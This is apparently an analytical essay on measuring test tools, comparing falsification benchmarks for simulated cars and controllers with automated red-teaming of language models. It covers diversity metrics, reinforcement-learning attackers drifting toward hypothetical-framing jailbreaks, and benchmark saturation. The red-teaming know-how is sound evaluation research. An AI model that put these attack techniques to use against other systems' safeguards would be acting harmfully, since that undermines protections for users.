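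Part-X, one of the algorithms in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates what share of the permitted inputs fail. It divides the input space into regions, runs simulations in each and fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value between the sampled points. If the predictions show with enough confidence that a region passes or fails, Part-X classifies it. Otherwise it splits the region and samples again. It then gives lower and upper bounds on the failing share at 95% confidence. For AT2 with free inputs, Khandait and colleagues report bounds of 9.45% and 18.0%. For AT1 the upper bound is 0.07%, which fits its reputation as a hard requirement.

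The competition's random baseline offers a check because it can be used to estimate how common failures are. If a share p of inputs fails, random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find a counterexample, so dividing the number of counterexamples it found by the number of simulations it ran estimates p.

| Requirement | Input format | Part-X bounds | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
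| AT2 | Free | 9.45% to 18.0% | 13% |
| AT1 | Free | 0% to 0.07% | 0% |
| AT2 | Fixed | 11.6% to 27.7% | 5.3% |
| AT52 | Fixed | 0% to 0% | 1.3% |
| CCx | Free | 0% to 0% | 0.1% |

The results agree in the first two rows but not in the other three. On AT52, the bounds put the share of failing inputs at essentially zero, although Part-X found a counterexample in all ten runs and random sampling found one in every 74 simulations. Part-X's statistical models may be missing small failing regions. With free inputs, some of the difference could also come from how each team described the signals. Khandait and colleagues do not analyze these results in depth, and I would not rely on a bound of zero.

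Even a correct share would not measure how many different failures there are, since 13% of the input space could be one large block or hundreds of scattered patches. The share also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. For the same car and the same first-gear requirement, AT51, Part-X gives 0% with free inputs and 22% to 59% with the fixed format. The regions themselves would be more informative, because an engineer could see whether the failing ones are neighbours.

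### Three measures for language models

The simplest measure compares words. Self-BLEU scores how much each prompt overlaps with the others in the set, and one minus Self-BLEU is a diversity score. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that counts single words. Word overlap can be a very poor guide to meaning. "The car exceeded the speed limit" and "That vehicle went too fast" describe the same failure but share no words, so their diversity is 1. Conversely, "The car exceeded the speed limit" and "The car exceeded the noise limit" describe different failures, but five of their six words match, so their diversity is only 0.17.

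A second measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the diversity of n prompts is the average over all pairs:

diversity = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over pairs i < j.

Embeddings handle synonyms better than word counts do, but the average distance between pairs can drop sharply when a tool adds rewordings, even if it still finds all the same failures. If two rewordings of one failure are 0.1 apart and two unrelated failures are 0.8 apart, a tool with a thousand rewordings of one failure scores 0.1 and a tool with ten unrelated failures scores 0.8. A third tool that finds the same ten failures and also 990 rewordings of one of them scores 0.11, because nearly all its pairs are rewordings.

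Coverage avoids this problem because extra rewordings cannot lower it. The tester draws up a grid in advance and counts how many cells the tool fills. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 154 cells, combining 14 risk categories, such as privacy and defamation, with 11 attack styles, such as role play and slang. For each cell, it keeps the prompt whose response gets the highest toxicity score, which is the probability a safety classifier assigns to the label "unsafe". Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the toxicity scores in the filled cells.

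Coverage, as defined, requires no minimum toxicity, so a prompt that elicits no toxicity still fills its cell. The QD-Score partly corrects this, but many weak results can still add up to a high score. A tool whose best prompt scores 0.3 in each of the 154 cells gets 46.2, slightly more than the 46 for a tool that scores 1 in 46 cells and has nothing elsewhere. If 0.5 is the threshold for success, the first tool has found no failures. The QDRT paper also plots the share of cells above each possible threshold, which would reveal this.

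### Why Rainbow Teaming scored almost zero

Rainbow Teaming is an attack method designed for diversity. It keeps a grid of risk categories and attack styles, stores a prompt for each cell, and uses a language model to rewrite stored prompts to fill or improve other cells. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework that puts 37 attack methods behind a common interface, gave it a diversity score below 0.001 against GPT-5.2. The paper describes such methods as generating "virtually identical prompts across different queries". The evolutionary method EvoSynth scored 0.820.

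The score is the average embedding distance between pairs of successful prompts, so it needs at least two successes. Against GPT-5.2, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on one of the 200 goals (0.5%), which leaves no pairs to compare, and the formula divides zero by zero. The published score of zero may be a default value that the program returns in this case. If so, it doesn't measure how varied the method's prompts are.

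I can't confirm this, because another entry doesn't fit the definition either. HADES, an attack that uses images, had a success rate of 0.0% on the same model and a diversity score of 0.604. If the score covers only successful prompts, HADES should not have one.

JOOD also scored below 0.001, but it met 65% of the goals, so too few successes cannot explain its low score. The study ran JOOD only on models that accept images, and a method can pair the same sentence with a different picture each time. If the embeddings covered only the text, the score would not reflect any of the variation in the pictures.

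The score also mixes the method's variety with the benchmark's. The prompts pursue different goals, so a tool that repeated each goal word for word would look fairly diverse. CodeAttack scored only 0.108, probably because its long fixed templates make up most of each prompt. That low score still suggests one technique applied to many subjects. To separate technique from subject, a tester has to compare several attacks on the same goal.

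In QDRT, by contrast, Rainbow Teaming covered 40% to 66% of the grid, or about 62 to 102 cells, depending on the target. QDRT's targets were smaller and older, and a cell could count as covered without a successful attack. Neither study establishes how diverse Rainbow Teaming's attacks are, but the near-zero score is not evidence that they are repetitive.

### How training for success narrows attacks

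Some tools train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each attack that succeeds. If one kind of attack earns most of the rewards, the attacker may stop trying others. Tava (2026) measured this over time in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, which trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each of three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

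After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 goals. Tava averaged the embedding distances between prompts for the same goal, then divided the result by the same average for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means training left the spread unchanged. Unlike OpenRT's score, this measure excludes variety that comes from the benchmark's goals, because it only compares prompts within a goal. Tava measured success against the original, untrained defender.

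| Run | Spread after training, relative to untrained | Same, matched for prompt length | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

In the second run, the ratio rose to 1.66 over the first two updates before declining, so a study that stopped after two updates would have reported a large gain in diversity.

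Prompt length accounts for some of the loss. Longer prompts tend to lie closer together even before training, and in two of the runs the average prompt roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the loss shrank from nearly 40% to about 30%. All three estimates stay clearly below 1, but their 95% intervals extend past 0.75, so they no longer clearly meet the study's criterion of a loss of more than a quarter.

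The techniques changed as well. Tava assigned each successful attack to one of seven technique families, using the nearest description. "Hypothetical framing", which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. By the end, it made up 79% of successes in the first run, while the third run had four families with shares between 17% and 32%. The two runs' embedding ratios at that point were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.62, so a tester who saw only those ratios would have thought the two attackers equally narrow.

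Training made the attackers' attempts more alike, but the attackers succeeded on more goals. With eight attempts per goal, the trained attackers met all 26 goals, while the untrained attackers met four to six. The ratio covers all valid attacks, including those that failed, so it is not evidence that the trained attackers found fewer kinds of failure. The untrained attackers tried many things but succeeded only 20 times in 624 attempts.

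The study tested only one version of the training and had nothing to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the loss comes from reinforcement learning in general, training against a changing defender, or particular settings. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results, which can make the intervals look more certain than they are.

### Rewarding diversity during training

QDRT builds variety into the reward. It trains four attacker models, each assigned some of the attack styles, and at each step instructs an attacker to produce a particular risk category and style. The reward multiplies three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested category, and that the prompt has the requested style. An attacker that uses the same style of attack for every instruction therefore gets little reward. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles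 according to which ones each attacker produces most.

Over five runs per target, QDRT covered 96% to 98% of the grid. GFlowNets, an earlier training method that also aims for variety, covered 74% to 80%, and REINFORCE, which rewards only success, covered 58% to 68%. Because the grid also shapes QDRT's reward, QDRT was partly trained to score well on it. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model not used in training relabel the attack styles. On Llama 3.1 8B, QDRT's QD-Score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 and GFlowNets' fell from 80.2 to 71.7, so QDRT still scored higher. The toxicity scores still came from the classifier used for the reward, so this check would not catch an attacker that had learned to fool that classifier.

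*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tested a simpler reward, which penalised similarity to a fixed collection of the untrained model's attacks. Without this penalty, training raised the success rate on familiar goals from 34% to 85%, but the successful attacks became slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. Adding the penalty in one configuration slightly lowered success on familiar goals, but raised it on new ones and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In another configuration, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to say which outcome is typical.

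That penalty is also weak because it compares new attacks only with the old collection, not with one another. An attacker could satisfy it with prompts that differ from the old ones but closely resemble each other. The separate evaluation of successful attacks would reveal this because it compared them with one another.

### Whether success and diversity trade off

Tava's results suggest that a tool loses variety as its success rate rises, plausibly because each attempt at something new leaves one fewer for what already works. The pattern is weaker across different tools. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, EvoSynth had a success rate of 99% and a diversity score of 0.820, while Mousetrap had a success rate of 97.5% and a diversity score of 0.174.

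QDRT's published numbers allow a more direct check of whether variety lowers quality. Dividing the QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives the average toxicity of the best prompt in each cell. If variety does lower quality, this average should fall as coverage rises.

| Target | REINFORCE | GFlowNets | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 (58% covered) | 0.70 (74%) | 0.69 (96%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (58%) | 0.67 (75%) | 0.62 (98%) |
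| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78 (68%) | 0.82 (80%) | 0.86 (98%) |

The average falls on Gemma, hardly changes on Llama and rises on Qwen. Some decline would be natural even without a trade-off, because the last cells a tool fills are probably the hardest.

PersonaTeaming extends RainbowPlus, a descendant of Rainbow Teaming, by rewriting prompts from the point of view of an invented person. Deng and colleagues tested it on six models and averaged the results:

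| Version | Success rate | Diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One fixed persona, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Generated personas of expert red-teamers | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated personas of ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Generated personas did better than RainbowPlus on both success and variety. Among the three persona versions, however, each gain in one comes with a loss in the other. It may be common that a weak tool can improve on both, while developers of a strong one eventually have to choose. The variety measure exaggerates the trade-off here, because prompts written around one persona share vocabulary even when they attack in different ways.

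### Combining success and diversity in a comparison

The most useful figure for a developer is the number of distinct, validated failures per unit of budget. By this measure, the two tools in the thought experiment differ by ten to one. However, the count depends on how "distinct" is defined. Tava counted two prompts as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.95, and even after training, only 13% to 21% of prompts met that threshold. Rewordings of one template can easily stay below it, so a tool's developers can inflate their count by choosing a strict definition of a duplicate. The organisers of a comparison therefore have to set the definition before they see the results.

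Like a success rate, the number depends on when counting stops, so a curve of distinct failures against budget is more informative than a single ratio.

Testers could group failures by what repairs them, as fuzzing engineers do. They would train the target to resist one group of attacks, then check which others stop working. But this requires effective training. In Tava's experiment, the defender trained on successful attacks after every round, and the typical success rate against the updated defender still rose from about 4% to about 40%. If an attack still works after such training, it may have a separate cause, or the training may have been too weak.

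Coverage at a fixed budget is easier to calculate, because the categories exist before the search begins. The transmission model, for example, has nine separate requirements that a tool can break, not counting AT6abc, which is broken only when one of its parts is. Ψ-TaLiRo's main algorithm, which shares its 1,500 simulations among the nine requirements, broke an average of 8.0 of them per run with the fixed input format. Uniform random sampling broke eight requirements in every run and AT1 in none, so a tester who checked each random input against all nine would also get 8.0.

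Ψ-TaLiRo and random sampling have equal scores but found different sets of failures. Ψ-TaLiRo found the AT1 failure in half its runs and sometimes missed AT6b or AT6c, which random sampling always found. An engineer who already uses random sampling could find the AT1 failure by adding Ψ-TaLiRo, but a simple count of failures doesn't reflect this. Comparisons should therefore also report which failures only one tool found.

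A tool can raise its coverage score by filling easy cells, or with prompts that the labelling program puts in a category they only superficially resemble. A minimum standard of success for each cell and an independent labeller reduce both problems. Choosing the grid still requires judgement, because splitting "role play" into five styles would favour tools that specialise in it, and a failure of a kind nobody anticipated has no cell of its own.

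Publishing success and diversity as separate scores avoids having to decide how to weight them, but separate scores are easy to manipulate. A developer could report the success rate from a configuration that sticks to reliable attacks and the diversity from one that explores more widely. Adding irrelevant random text to each prompt could increase the distance between embeddings without changing the attack. And if the diversity score includes failed attempts, a tool that tries thousands of useless ideas will score very well. Both scores need to come from the same run, and the diversity score should cover only validated successes and be reported with the number of them. Reporting that number would have made it immediately clear that Rainbow Teaming had only one success.

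### When many versions of one failure are useful

A developer who has just repaired a failure needs to know whether the repair works beyond the prompt that revealed it. A tool that finds a thousand rewordings of that prompt is better for testing this than one that finds ten unrelated failures, because the second tool provides only one relevant prompt. If 50 of the thousand rewordings still produce the failure, the repair has blocked most wordings without removing the cause.

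Success rate on a single goal is also the right measure when one failure is serious enough to block a release, provided that the tester names the goal before choosing the tool. If a medical chatbot sometimes recommends a lethal dose, its developer needs to know how often this happens and how small a change in wording triggers it. Finding nine milder failures in other areas would not help the developer decide whether to release the chatbot.

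## When a benchmark stops separating tools

A benchmark item can help rank two tools only if one sometimes succeeds on it when the other fails. If both always succeed or both always fail, the item affects their scores equally. A benchmark is saturated when its items no longer separate better tools from worse ones, usually because all the good tools solve nearly all of them. Items that no tool solves also don't help rank tools, though they make the benchmark look hard.

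### What solved and unsolved items do to a ranking

Suppose two tools succeed on an item with probabilities a and b. If each makes one run, they get different results with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

If two tools succeed 70% and 30% of the time, one run of each will give different results 58% of the time. For tools that succeed 99% and 95% of the time, that falls to about 6%, although the second tool fails five times as often as the first. With ten runs each, those two tools would both score ten out of ten more than half the time. Likewise, tools with success rates of 1% and 5% would both score zero more than half the time.

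Saturated items make real differences between tools look small. If 12 of 21 items are saturated and one tool leads by 30 percentage points on the other nine, its overall lead is only about 13 points.

In 2019, ARCH-COMP's organisers, Ernst and colleagues, found that tools often succeeded in all 50 runs with far fewer than the permitted 300 simulations, whether they used a sophisticated algorithm or little more than random sampling. They concluded that the problems had to be harder, and suggested publishing the success rate of random sampling for each requirement, which the competition now does for most of them.

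The benchmark still includes the old requirements, however. In the 2026 results with the fixed input format, every tool and the random baseline succeeded in all ten runs on five of the ten transmission requirements. Comparing how many simulations each tool needed does not help much on some of these. On AT51, the first-gear requirement, random sampling needed 20.5 simulations on average, and five of the seven tools needed more.

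A requirement that random sampling always violates can still expose a weak tool. With a free choice of input format, ARIsTEO failed to find a violation in all ten runs on AT6b and AT6c, two of the requirements on low-revving cars, while random sampling found one in all ten. Easy items are therefore worth keeping as a check that a tool works, but they can't show which of two good tools is better.

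### Random search and a claim of 14 first places

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier, their tool that uses a language model to propose each input, with the entrants in the 2025 competition. They ranked tools by falsification rate and broke ties by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements.

In the same results, random search succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of the 21 requirements, and LLM-Falsifier took 10 of its 14 first places on those 12. On the other nine, LLM-Falsifier came first on four, came third on one, and found no counterexample on four.

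This weakens the claim without refuting it. On the 12 easy requirements, first place depends entirely on the number of simulations, and some of those differences are far too large to be luck. On AT6b, LLM-Falsifier needed an average of 4.7 simulations and random search needed 251.3. But the best competition tool, FReaK, needed only 6.2. LLM-Falsifier placed first on ten of the easy requirements, and on nine of those it led the best competition tool by about four simulations or fewer, including one tie.

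The tenth is CC5, a requirement on the chasing cars, where LLM-Falsifier needed 17.1 simulations and the best competition tool needed 31.4. Random search beat every tool in the competition, with 28.5. The number of simulations random search needs varies from run to run by about as much as its average. If LLM-Falsifier's number varies in the same way, two equally good methods would produce a gap like 17.1 against 28.5 about a quarter of the time.

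Using fewer simulations also matters little when simulations are fast. LLM-Falsifier took about 82 seconds per step on the transmission model, so breaking AT6b took over six minutes. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) measured about 0.3 seconds per simulation of the same car. At that speed, random search would finish its 251 simulations in little more than a minute. The comparison is rough because the machines and input formats differed.

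The four first places outside the easy group are AT1, CCx, NNx and F16. AT1 and CCx are good evidence. Random search never broke AT1, while LLM-Falsifier broke it on its first simulation every time. On CCx, LLM-Falsifier needed 9 simulations against FReaK's 110.5, and random search succeeded in only seven of ten runs. NNx and F16 are less clear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random search as scoring zero on both NNx (the levitating magnet) and F16 (the aircraft), but Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) state in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that nobody ran random search on these with the free input format. With the fixed format, random search broke NNx in eight of ten runs. On F16, LLM-Falsifier only tied with FReaK.

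### Making requirements harder

The simplest way to make a requirement harder is to move its threshold. The organisers chose the limits for the fuel-control model so that finding a counterexample would be "possible but reasonably hard", as Ernst and colleagues put it.

A small change to a requirement can make a benchmark much harder. One requirement is that a levitating magnet must settle at its target position, within a tolerance that depends on a constant, β. A higher β allows a larger error and so leaves fewer counterexamples. In 2019, the tool S-TaLiRo succeeded in all 50 runs with β at 0.03, but in only four of 50 with β at 0.04. The harder version separated the entrants well in 2025, when one tool succeeded in all ten of its runs, another in eight, and three others in none.

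A failure threshold that is hard to reach in one input format may be easy to reach in another. Peltomäki and Porres tested a simplified driving program, which fails if the car strays more than 4.40 units from the road. They chose that limit so that random search would succeed in fewer than 20% of 300-simulation runs. They then described the roads by five, seven or nine numbers and compared random search with WOGAN, their tool, which trains a neural network to generate varied failing inputs.

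| Numbers describing each road | Random search | WOGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 88% |
| 7 | 64% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

When five numbers describe each road, WOGAN has a clear lead. With nine numbers and the same limit, the success rate no longer separates the two methods, probably because more numbers allow more complicated roads. WOGAN had also used 300 simulations for training before the 300 counted here.

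Testers can also filter out easy items. Peltomäki and Porres dropped any competition requirement that random search broke in more than half of 50 runs of 75 simulations each. This roughly amounts to dropping requirements that more than 0.9% of inputs break, since 1 − 0.991⁷⁵ ≈ 0.5.

The filter is neutral between the competing tools, but 75 simulations turned out to be too few. The study went on to allow 1,500 simulations per run, and with that many, random search would almost always break a requirement for which 0.9% of inputs fail. Ten competition requirements remained after filtering. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 50:

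| Requirement | Random search | WOGAN |
|---|---|---|
| CC3 | 50 | 50 |
| NN (β = 0.03) | 50 | 50 |
| AT6a | 49 | 50 |
| AT6c | 46 | 50 |
| AFC27 | 45 | 21 |
| AT6b | 37 | 50 |
| F16 | 3 | 0 |
| NN (β = 0.04) | 0 | 1 |
| AT1 | 0 | 0 |
| CC4 | 0 | 0 |

Only AT6b and AFC27 show a clear difference, and a different method does better on each. Two equally good methods would produce a gap as large as the one on AT6c about 12% of the time. CC3 should probably not have passed the filter, because random samples of 1,500 inputs contained an average of nearly 58 distinct failures. At that rate, random search would break CC3 within 75 simulations about 95% of the time.

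A saturated requirement can still be useful if the tester measures something other than success rate. On AT6a the two methods succeeded almost equally often, but WOGAN's samples contained about 451 distinct failures on average, compared with about four in the random samples. This supports Peltomäki and Porres's main claim, which was about variety.

### Requirements that no tool solves

Peltomäki and Porres also dropped the steam condenser requirement (SC) and one of the fuel-control requirements (AFC33) because at most one tool had solved either of them in the 2023 competition. Dropping a requirement makes sense if no tool has solved it, but if exactly one tool has, that may be the most important thing a benchmark can reveal about it.

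The later history of both requirements shows what such a filter can miss. SC says that the condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. In 2019, with the free input format, S-TaLiRo broke it in all 50 runs using a gradient-following search, while every other tool failed. In 2025 only FReaK broke it, succeeding in all ten runs with an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no other tool succeeded, so a reader who saw only that year's table might think SC has no counterexample. Results for AFC33 moved in the opposite direction, and by 2025 two tools were breaking it in every run, one of them on the first simulation.

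If no tool has ever solved an item, the system may satisfy the requirement, the counterexamples may be too rare for today's tools to find, or someone may have set up the problem incorrectly. More failed searches will not settle which explanation is right. Organisers can avoid some of this uncertainty by including only items with at least one known counterexample, which they keep secret until the results are in. This guarantees that every item is solvable, but it excludes items whose counterexamples the organisers can't find.

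Robustness values give some information about failed runs. On AT1, neither WOGAN nor random search found a counterexample in 50 runs. But after Peltomäki and Porres rescaled the robustness values to between 0 and 1, a quarter of WOGAN's inputs scored 0.099 or less, compared with 0.270 for random search. WOGAN was therefore much better at producing near misses. On CC4, another requirement that both failed to break, the corresponding values were almost identical, at 0.006 and 0.007. A tool that gets closer to a counterexample may never find one, so these figures are better reported separately than as partial credit towards a success rate.

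### Generating new problems

In 2025 the organisers added five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, to the competition. The program FalBenchGen generates them, starting from a requirement. Khandait and colleagues write that each model learns from input and output signals that satisfy a particular formula. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)*, which also uses the five models, specifies that each is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a signal step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The trained network takes the place of the car or aircraft.

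If all the training signals satisfy the requirement that the tools later try to break, any counterexample must come from an input on which the network behaves differently from its training examples. Neural networks often do this on unfamiliar inputs, but nobody designs the failures one by one, so it can be hard to predict how many there will be.

SB1 requires only that the output b always stay below 20. SB2 is more complicated, requiring that whenever b is at or below 90 during the first 18 seconds, it drop below 50 at some point in the following six. No tool broke SB2 in 2025 or 2026. SB3 and SB5 were more useful for comparison because the number of successful runs per entrant in 2026 ranged from one to ten on SB3 and from zero to ten on SB5.

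The main objection to synthetic models is that they may not resemble real systems. A car's speed physically can't jump, and an engineer knows roughly what the throttle does. A signal called b has no such meaning, so a tool that uses engineering knowledge loses an advantage it would have on a real project. The inputs are also simpler. A synthetic model takes one or two signals with at most four constant pieces each, so an input is at most eight numbers. A tool that searches well over eight numbers may do badly on the chasing cars, which need 40 in the fixed format.

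On the other hand, some of the competition's realistic models also contain neural networks, including the magnet's controller and the condenser's. Synthetic models also test the search algorithm separately from what its developers know about cars. The organisers could check how much the objection matters by comparing the tools' rankings on synthetic and realistic models, but too few tools attempted the synthetic ones in 2026 to allow this. New models also have to be added to the validator, and the 2026 report lists SB1 to SB5 among those not yet supported.

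### Language models as changing targets

The same benchmark can be too easy to separate strong attack tools and too hard to separate weak ones. In OpenRT's tests on GPT-5.2, described earlier, EvoSynth met 198 of the 200 goals, Mousetrap 195, Rainbow Teaming one and HADES none. Even if EvoSynth met every goal that Mousetrap did, they would differ on only three goals. When two equally good tools differ on three goals, all three favor the same tool a quarter of the time. The 200 goals clearly separate the first two tools from the last two, but they can't rank the tools within either pair.

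HarmBench also shows signs that it no longer separates the strongest attacks. When it appeared in 2024, no method worked well against every model. In the 2026 tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM met an average of 98.7% of the benchmark's standard text goals. A better attack could raise that rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, which is less than many judges' error rates. The same goals still separated other attacks, such as TAP and Best-of-N on GPT-4o.

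In falsification, the target stays the same. The simulated car of 2026 has the same weaknesses as the car of 2019, so a tool that breaks more requirements than its predecessors under the same rules is better at finding failures. Language models, however, are replaced every few months, and results depend heavily on the target. DeepInception's fixed templates met over half the goals on one model and none on another. A high success rate in a new paper may therefore mean that the researchers chose a weak target. On the smallest Llama 2 model, even repeating the unmodified requests met most of one benchmark's goals, which left little room for any attack to do better.

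Newer models can have the opposite problem, especially when the budget is small. Suppose each attempt by tool A has a 0.1% chance of success on any goal, and each attempt by tool B has a 0.2% chance. On a benchmark of 200 goals, they would be expected to meet the following numbers of goals:

| Attempts per goal | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 |

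Tool B is twice as good per attempt in every row, but the difference would be visible only in the middle one. Real goals vary in difficulty, so the change would be more gradual. Testers can often make a benchmark useful again by allowing fewer attempts if it is saturated, or more if it seems impossible. The full curve of success against number of attempts shows where the tools differ.

A renewable benchmark, which replaces some of its goals in each edition, is the closest counterpart to FalBenchGen. New goals alone do not solve the problem, because a model that refuses nothing will comply with those too. They also make scores harder to compare over time. If a tool's success rate falls from 90% to 70% on a new set, the new goals may be harder, or the developer may have improved the target model. To separate these explanations, the organisers can keep some of the old goals and run a few old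 tools and the repetition baseline on both sets of goals, against both the old and new targets. This requires targets that remain available, which favours models with downloadable weights.

### How to test a benchmark for saturation

The random baseline is the easiest place to start. Testers should run it themselves, with the same budget and input format as the tools, because results from elsewhere may not transfer. On AFC27, for example, the competition's random baseline failed in all ten runs, while Peltomäki and Porres's succeeded in 45 of 50. Both allowed 1,500 simulations, and the gap is too large to be chance, so the set-ups must have differed in some other way.

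Random search can also fail on problems that other simple methods solve. It almost never breaks AT1, for example, but full throttle does. In 2019 Breach started by trying up to 64 combinations of extreme values, and it broke AT1 after 11 simulations in all 50 free-format runs, before its optimiser had started. NNx may be similar. A small language model broke it on the first simulation in every run, even when Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues withheld the requirement and the signal names. A good baseline therefore includes both random inputs and a few fixed ones, such as all maximum or all minimum values. For language models, the equivalent of these fixed inputs is a short list of well-known prompt templates.

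Next, testers can look at the spread between tools on each item. With ten runs each, a tool must fail at least five times to be significantly worse than one that always succeeds. In the 2026 fixed-format results, only two of the ten transmission requirements, AT1 and AT6b, show a gap that large, and on AT6b only ARIsTEO fell that far behind. The ten requirements therefore rank tools by falsification rate little better than one or two would.

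Finally, testers can drop the items that the baseline solves and check whether the ranking changes. LLM-Falsifier and FReaK are a good example. Under the ranking rule that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used, the two compare as follows:

| | 12 requirements that random search always breaks | Other 9 requirements | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Falsifier better | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Tied | 1 | 1 | 2 |
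| FReaK better | 2 | 5 | 7 |

LLM-Falsifier wins the overall comparison, but FReaK wins on the requirements that random search does not always break. Nine requirements are too few to prove that FReaK is the better tool. The simulation limits also differed, because LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations to save money but FReaK could use 1,500. On CC4, FReaK needed 177 simulations on average, while LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five of its ten runs within its limit of 100. The order of the two tools depends on which requirements the benchmark includes, so 12 wins to seven is weak evidence that either is better.

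Testers need to decide which items to drop before they see the competing tools' results. If they keep only the items on which the tools differ most, they will exaggerate the differences, because some of them are due to luck. If they keep only the items that defeat a particular tool, they put that tool at a disadvantage. The random baseline may also have been unlucky on some of the items that remain after filtering. Running it again on those items, with new random inputs, gives a fairer estimate of how hard they are.

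## How tools become fitted to a benchmark

Anyone who enters ARCH-COMP can study its models and requirements for years before running a tool on them. The goals in language-model benchmarks are usually public too. A tool may therefore score well because it is good at finding failures in general, or because its developers have fitted it to the failures in the benchmark.

Researchers often call any such fitting "tuning", but the word covers four practices that differ in how much of the advantage a user would keep on a new system.

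| Practice | Example | Advantage on a new system |
|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge of the domain | Knowing that more throttle makes a car faster | Remains wherever the knowledge applies |
| Choosing settings on the scored items | Using the smallest data set that still finds the known failure | Uncertain |
| Remembering a public benchmark | A language model has read the answers in training | None |
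| Reporting selectively | Publishing the best of 20 configurations | None |

Selective reporting can inflate a tool's score without improving the tool. Suppose a team tries 20 settings with ten runs each, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one setting succeeds eight or more times is about two in three. If the team publishes only that setting, readers see a success rate of at least 80%. Repeating the ten runs with new random numbers would probably show that the result was luck. But if a setting really is better on the benchmark's requirements and worse on others, only testing it on new requirements can show that.

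### Objectives written by hand for each requirement

ATheNA blends the robustness value with scores that its developers wrote after reverse-engineering the competition's models. For each requirement, they also weighted the two according to their confidence in each. Khandait and colleagues print the full list.

Some of the scores use only what an engineer could learn from the requirement itself. For example, the pacemaker must deliver at least eight pulses within ten seconds, so ATheNA's score favours inputs that keep the pacing rate low. With the fixed input format, ATheNA broke this requirement in all ten runs, after 129.7 simulations on average. Uniform random sampling broke it in six runs, after an average of 575.8 simulations.

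Other scores look more like descriptions of an input already known to fail. For AT51, the first-gear requirement, the score favours inputs whose first three throttle values are close to 35%, 0% and 50%, with as much braking as possible. The robustness value, which measures how close a run came to failing, has a weight of zero, so only this pattern guides the search. With free inputs, ATheNA found inputs that violated AT51 in five of ten runs and random sampling did so in one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. With the fixed format and the same score, ATheNA needed more simulations than random sampling (85.9 against 20.5).

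The score for SB2, one of the synthetic models, targets an input of 0.35 at the start and 0 after six seconds. SB2's signals have no physical meaning, so the 0.35 can only have come from studying the model. Tuning the score this way did not help, since no tool has broken SB2.

This work helped ATheNA little on the automatic transmission. With the fixed format, it needed more simulations than random sampling on five of the nine requirements that both broke. Neither broke AT1, the speed requirement, even though ATheNA's score for AT1 favours the high throttle and low brake that break it. Fitting a tool to a benchmark makes its results harder to interpret, even when they are poor, because readers can't tell how the tool would do on a model nobody had reverse-engineered.

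FlexiFal's developers fitted a simpler setting, the size of the batch of simulations that trains its decision tree. They chose it by trial and error, aiming for the smallest batch that still led to a counterexample. The published results show signs of this fitting. With the fixed format, the mean and median number of simulations are both 75 on AT52, both 280 on CC3 and both 170 on AFC33, so the runs on each requirement probably all used the same number.

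FlexiFal's developers largely chose its published simulation count, which leaves out the trials they needed to choose it. If they had tried batches of 50, 75 and 100 with ten runs each, they would have run 2,250 simulations to publish a figure of 75. They did not tune very aggressively, though, since random sampling breaks CC3 after about 20 simulations. Random sampling never broke AFC33, so FlexiFal's ten successes out of ten there are impressive even if the true count, including tuning, was several times higher.

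### What counts as a reasonable setting

The competition's one rule against this kind of fitting is that a team's own input format must be "reasonable" and not rely on knowledge of the solution. The participants also prefer that a tool use the same settings across requirements and models. Because the problems vary so much, they decided to judge compliance by common sense.

The rule appears among the instructions for input formats, and Khandait and colleagues give no similar rule for search objectives or batch sizes. If the rule applied to those too, ATheNA's pacemaker score would pass and its AT51 score would probably fail.

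Even a common-sense input format can help a tool a great deal. FalCAuN tries only three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100) and two brake positions (0 and 325). An engineer could justify these values without knowing any solution, and FalCAuN uses them for the whole transmission model. But they include full throttle, which AT1 needs and which a tool sampling the whole range almost never picks at every point. FalCAuN broke AT1 in all ten runs.

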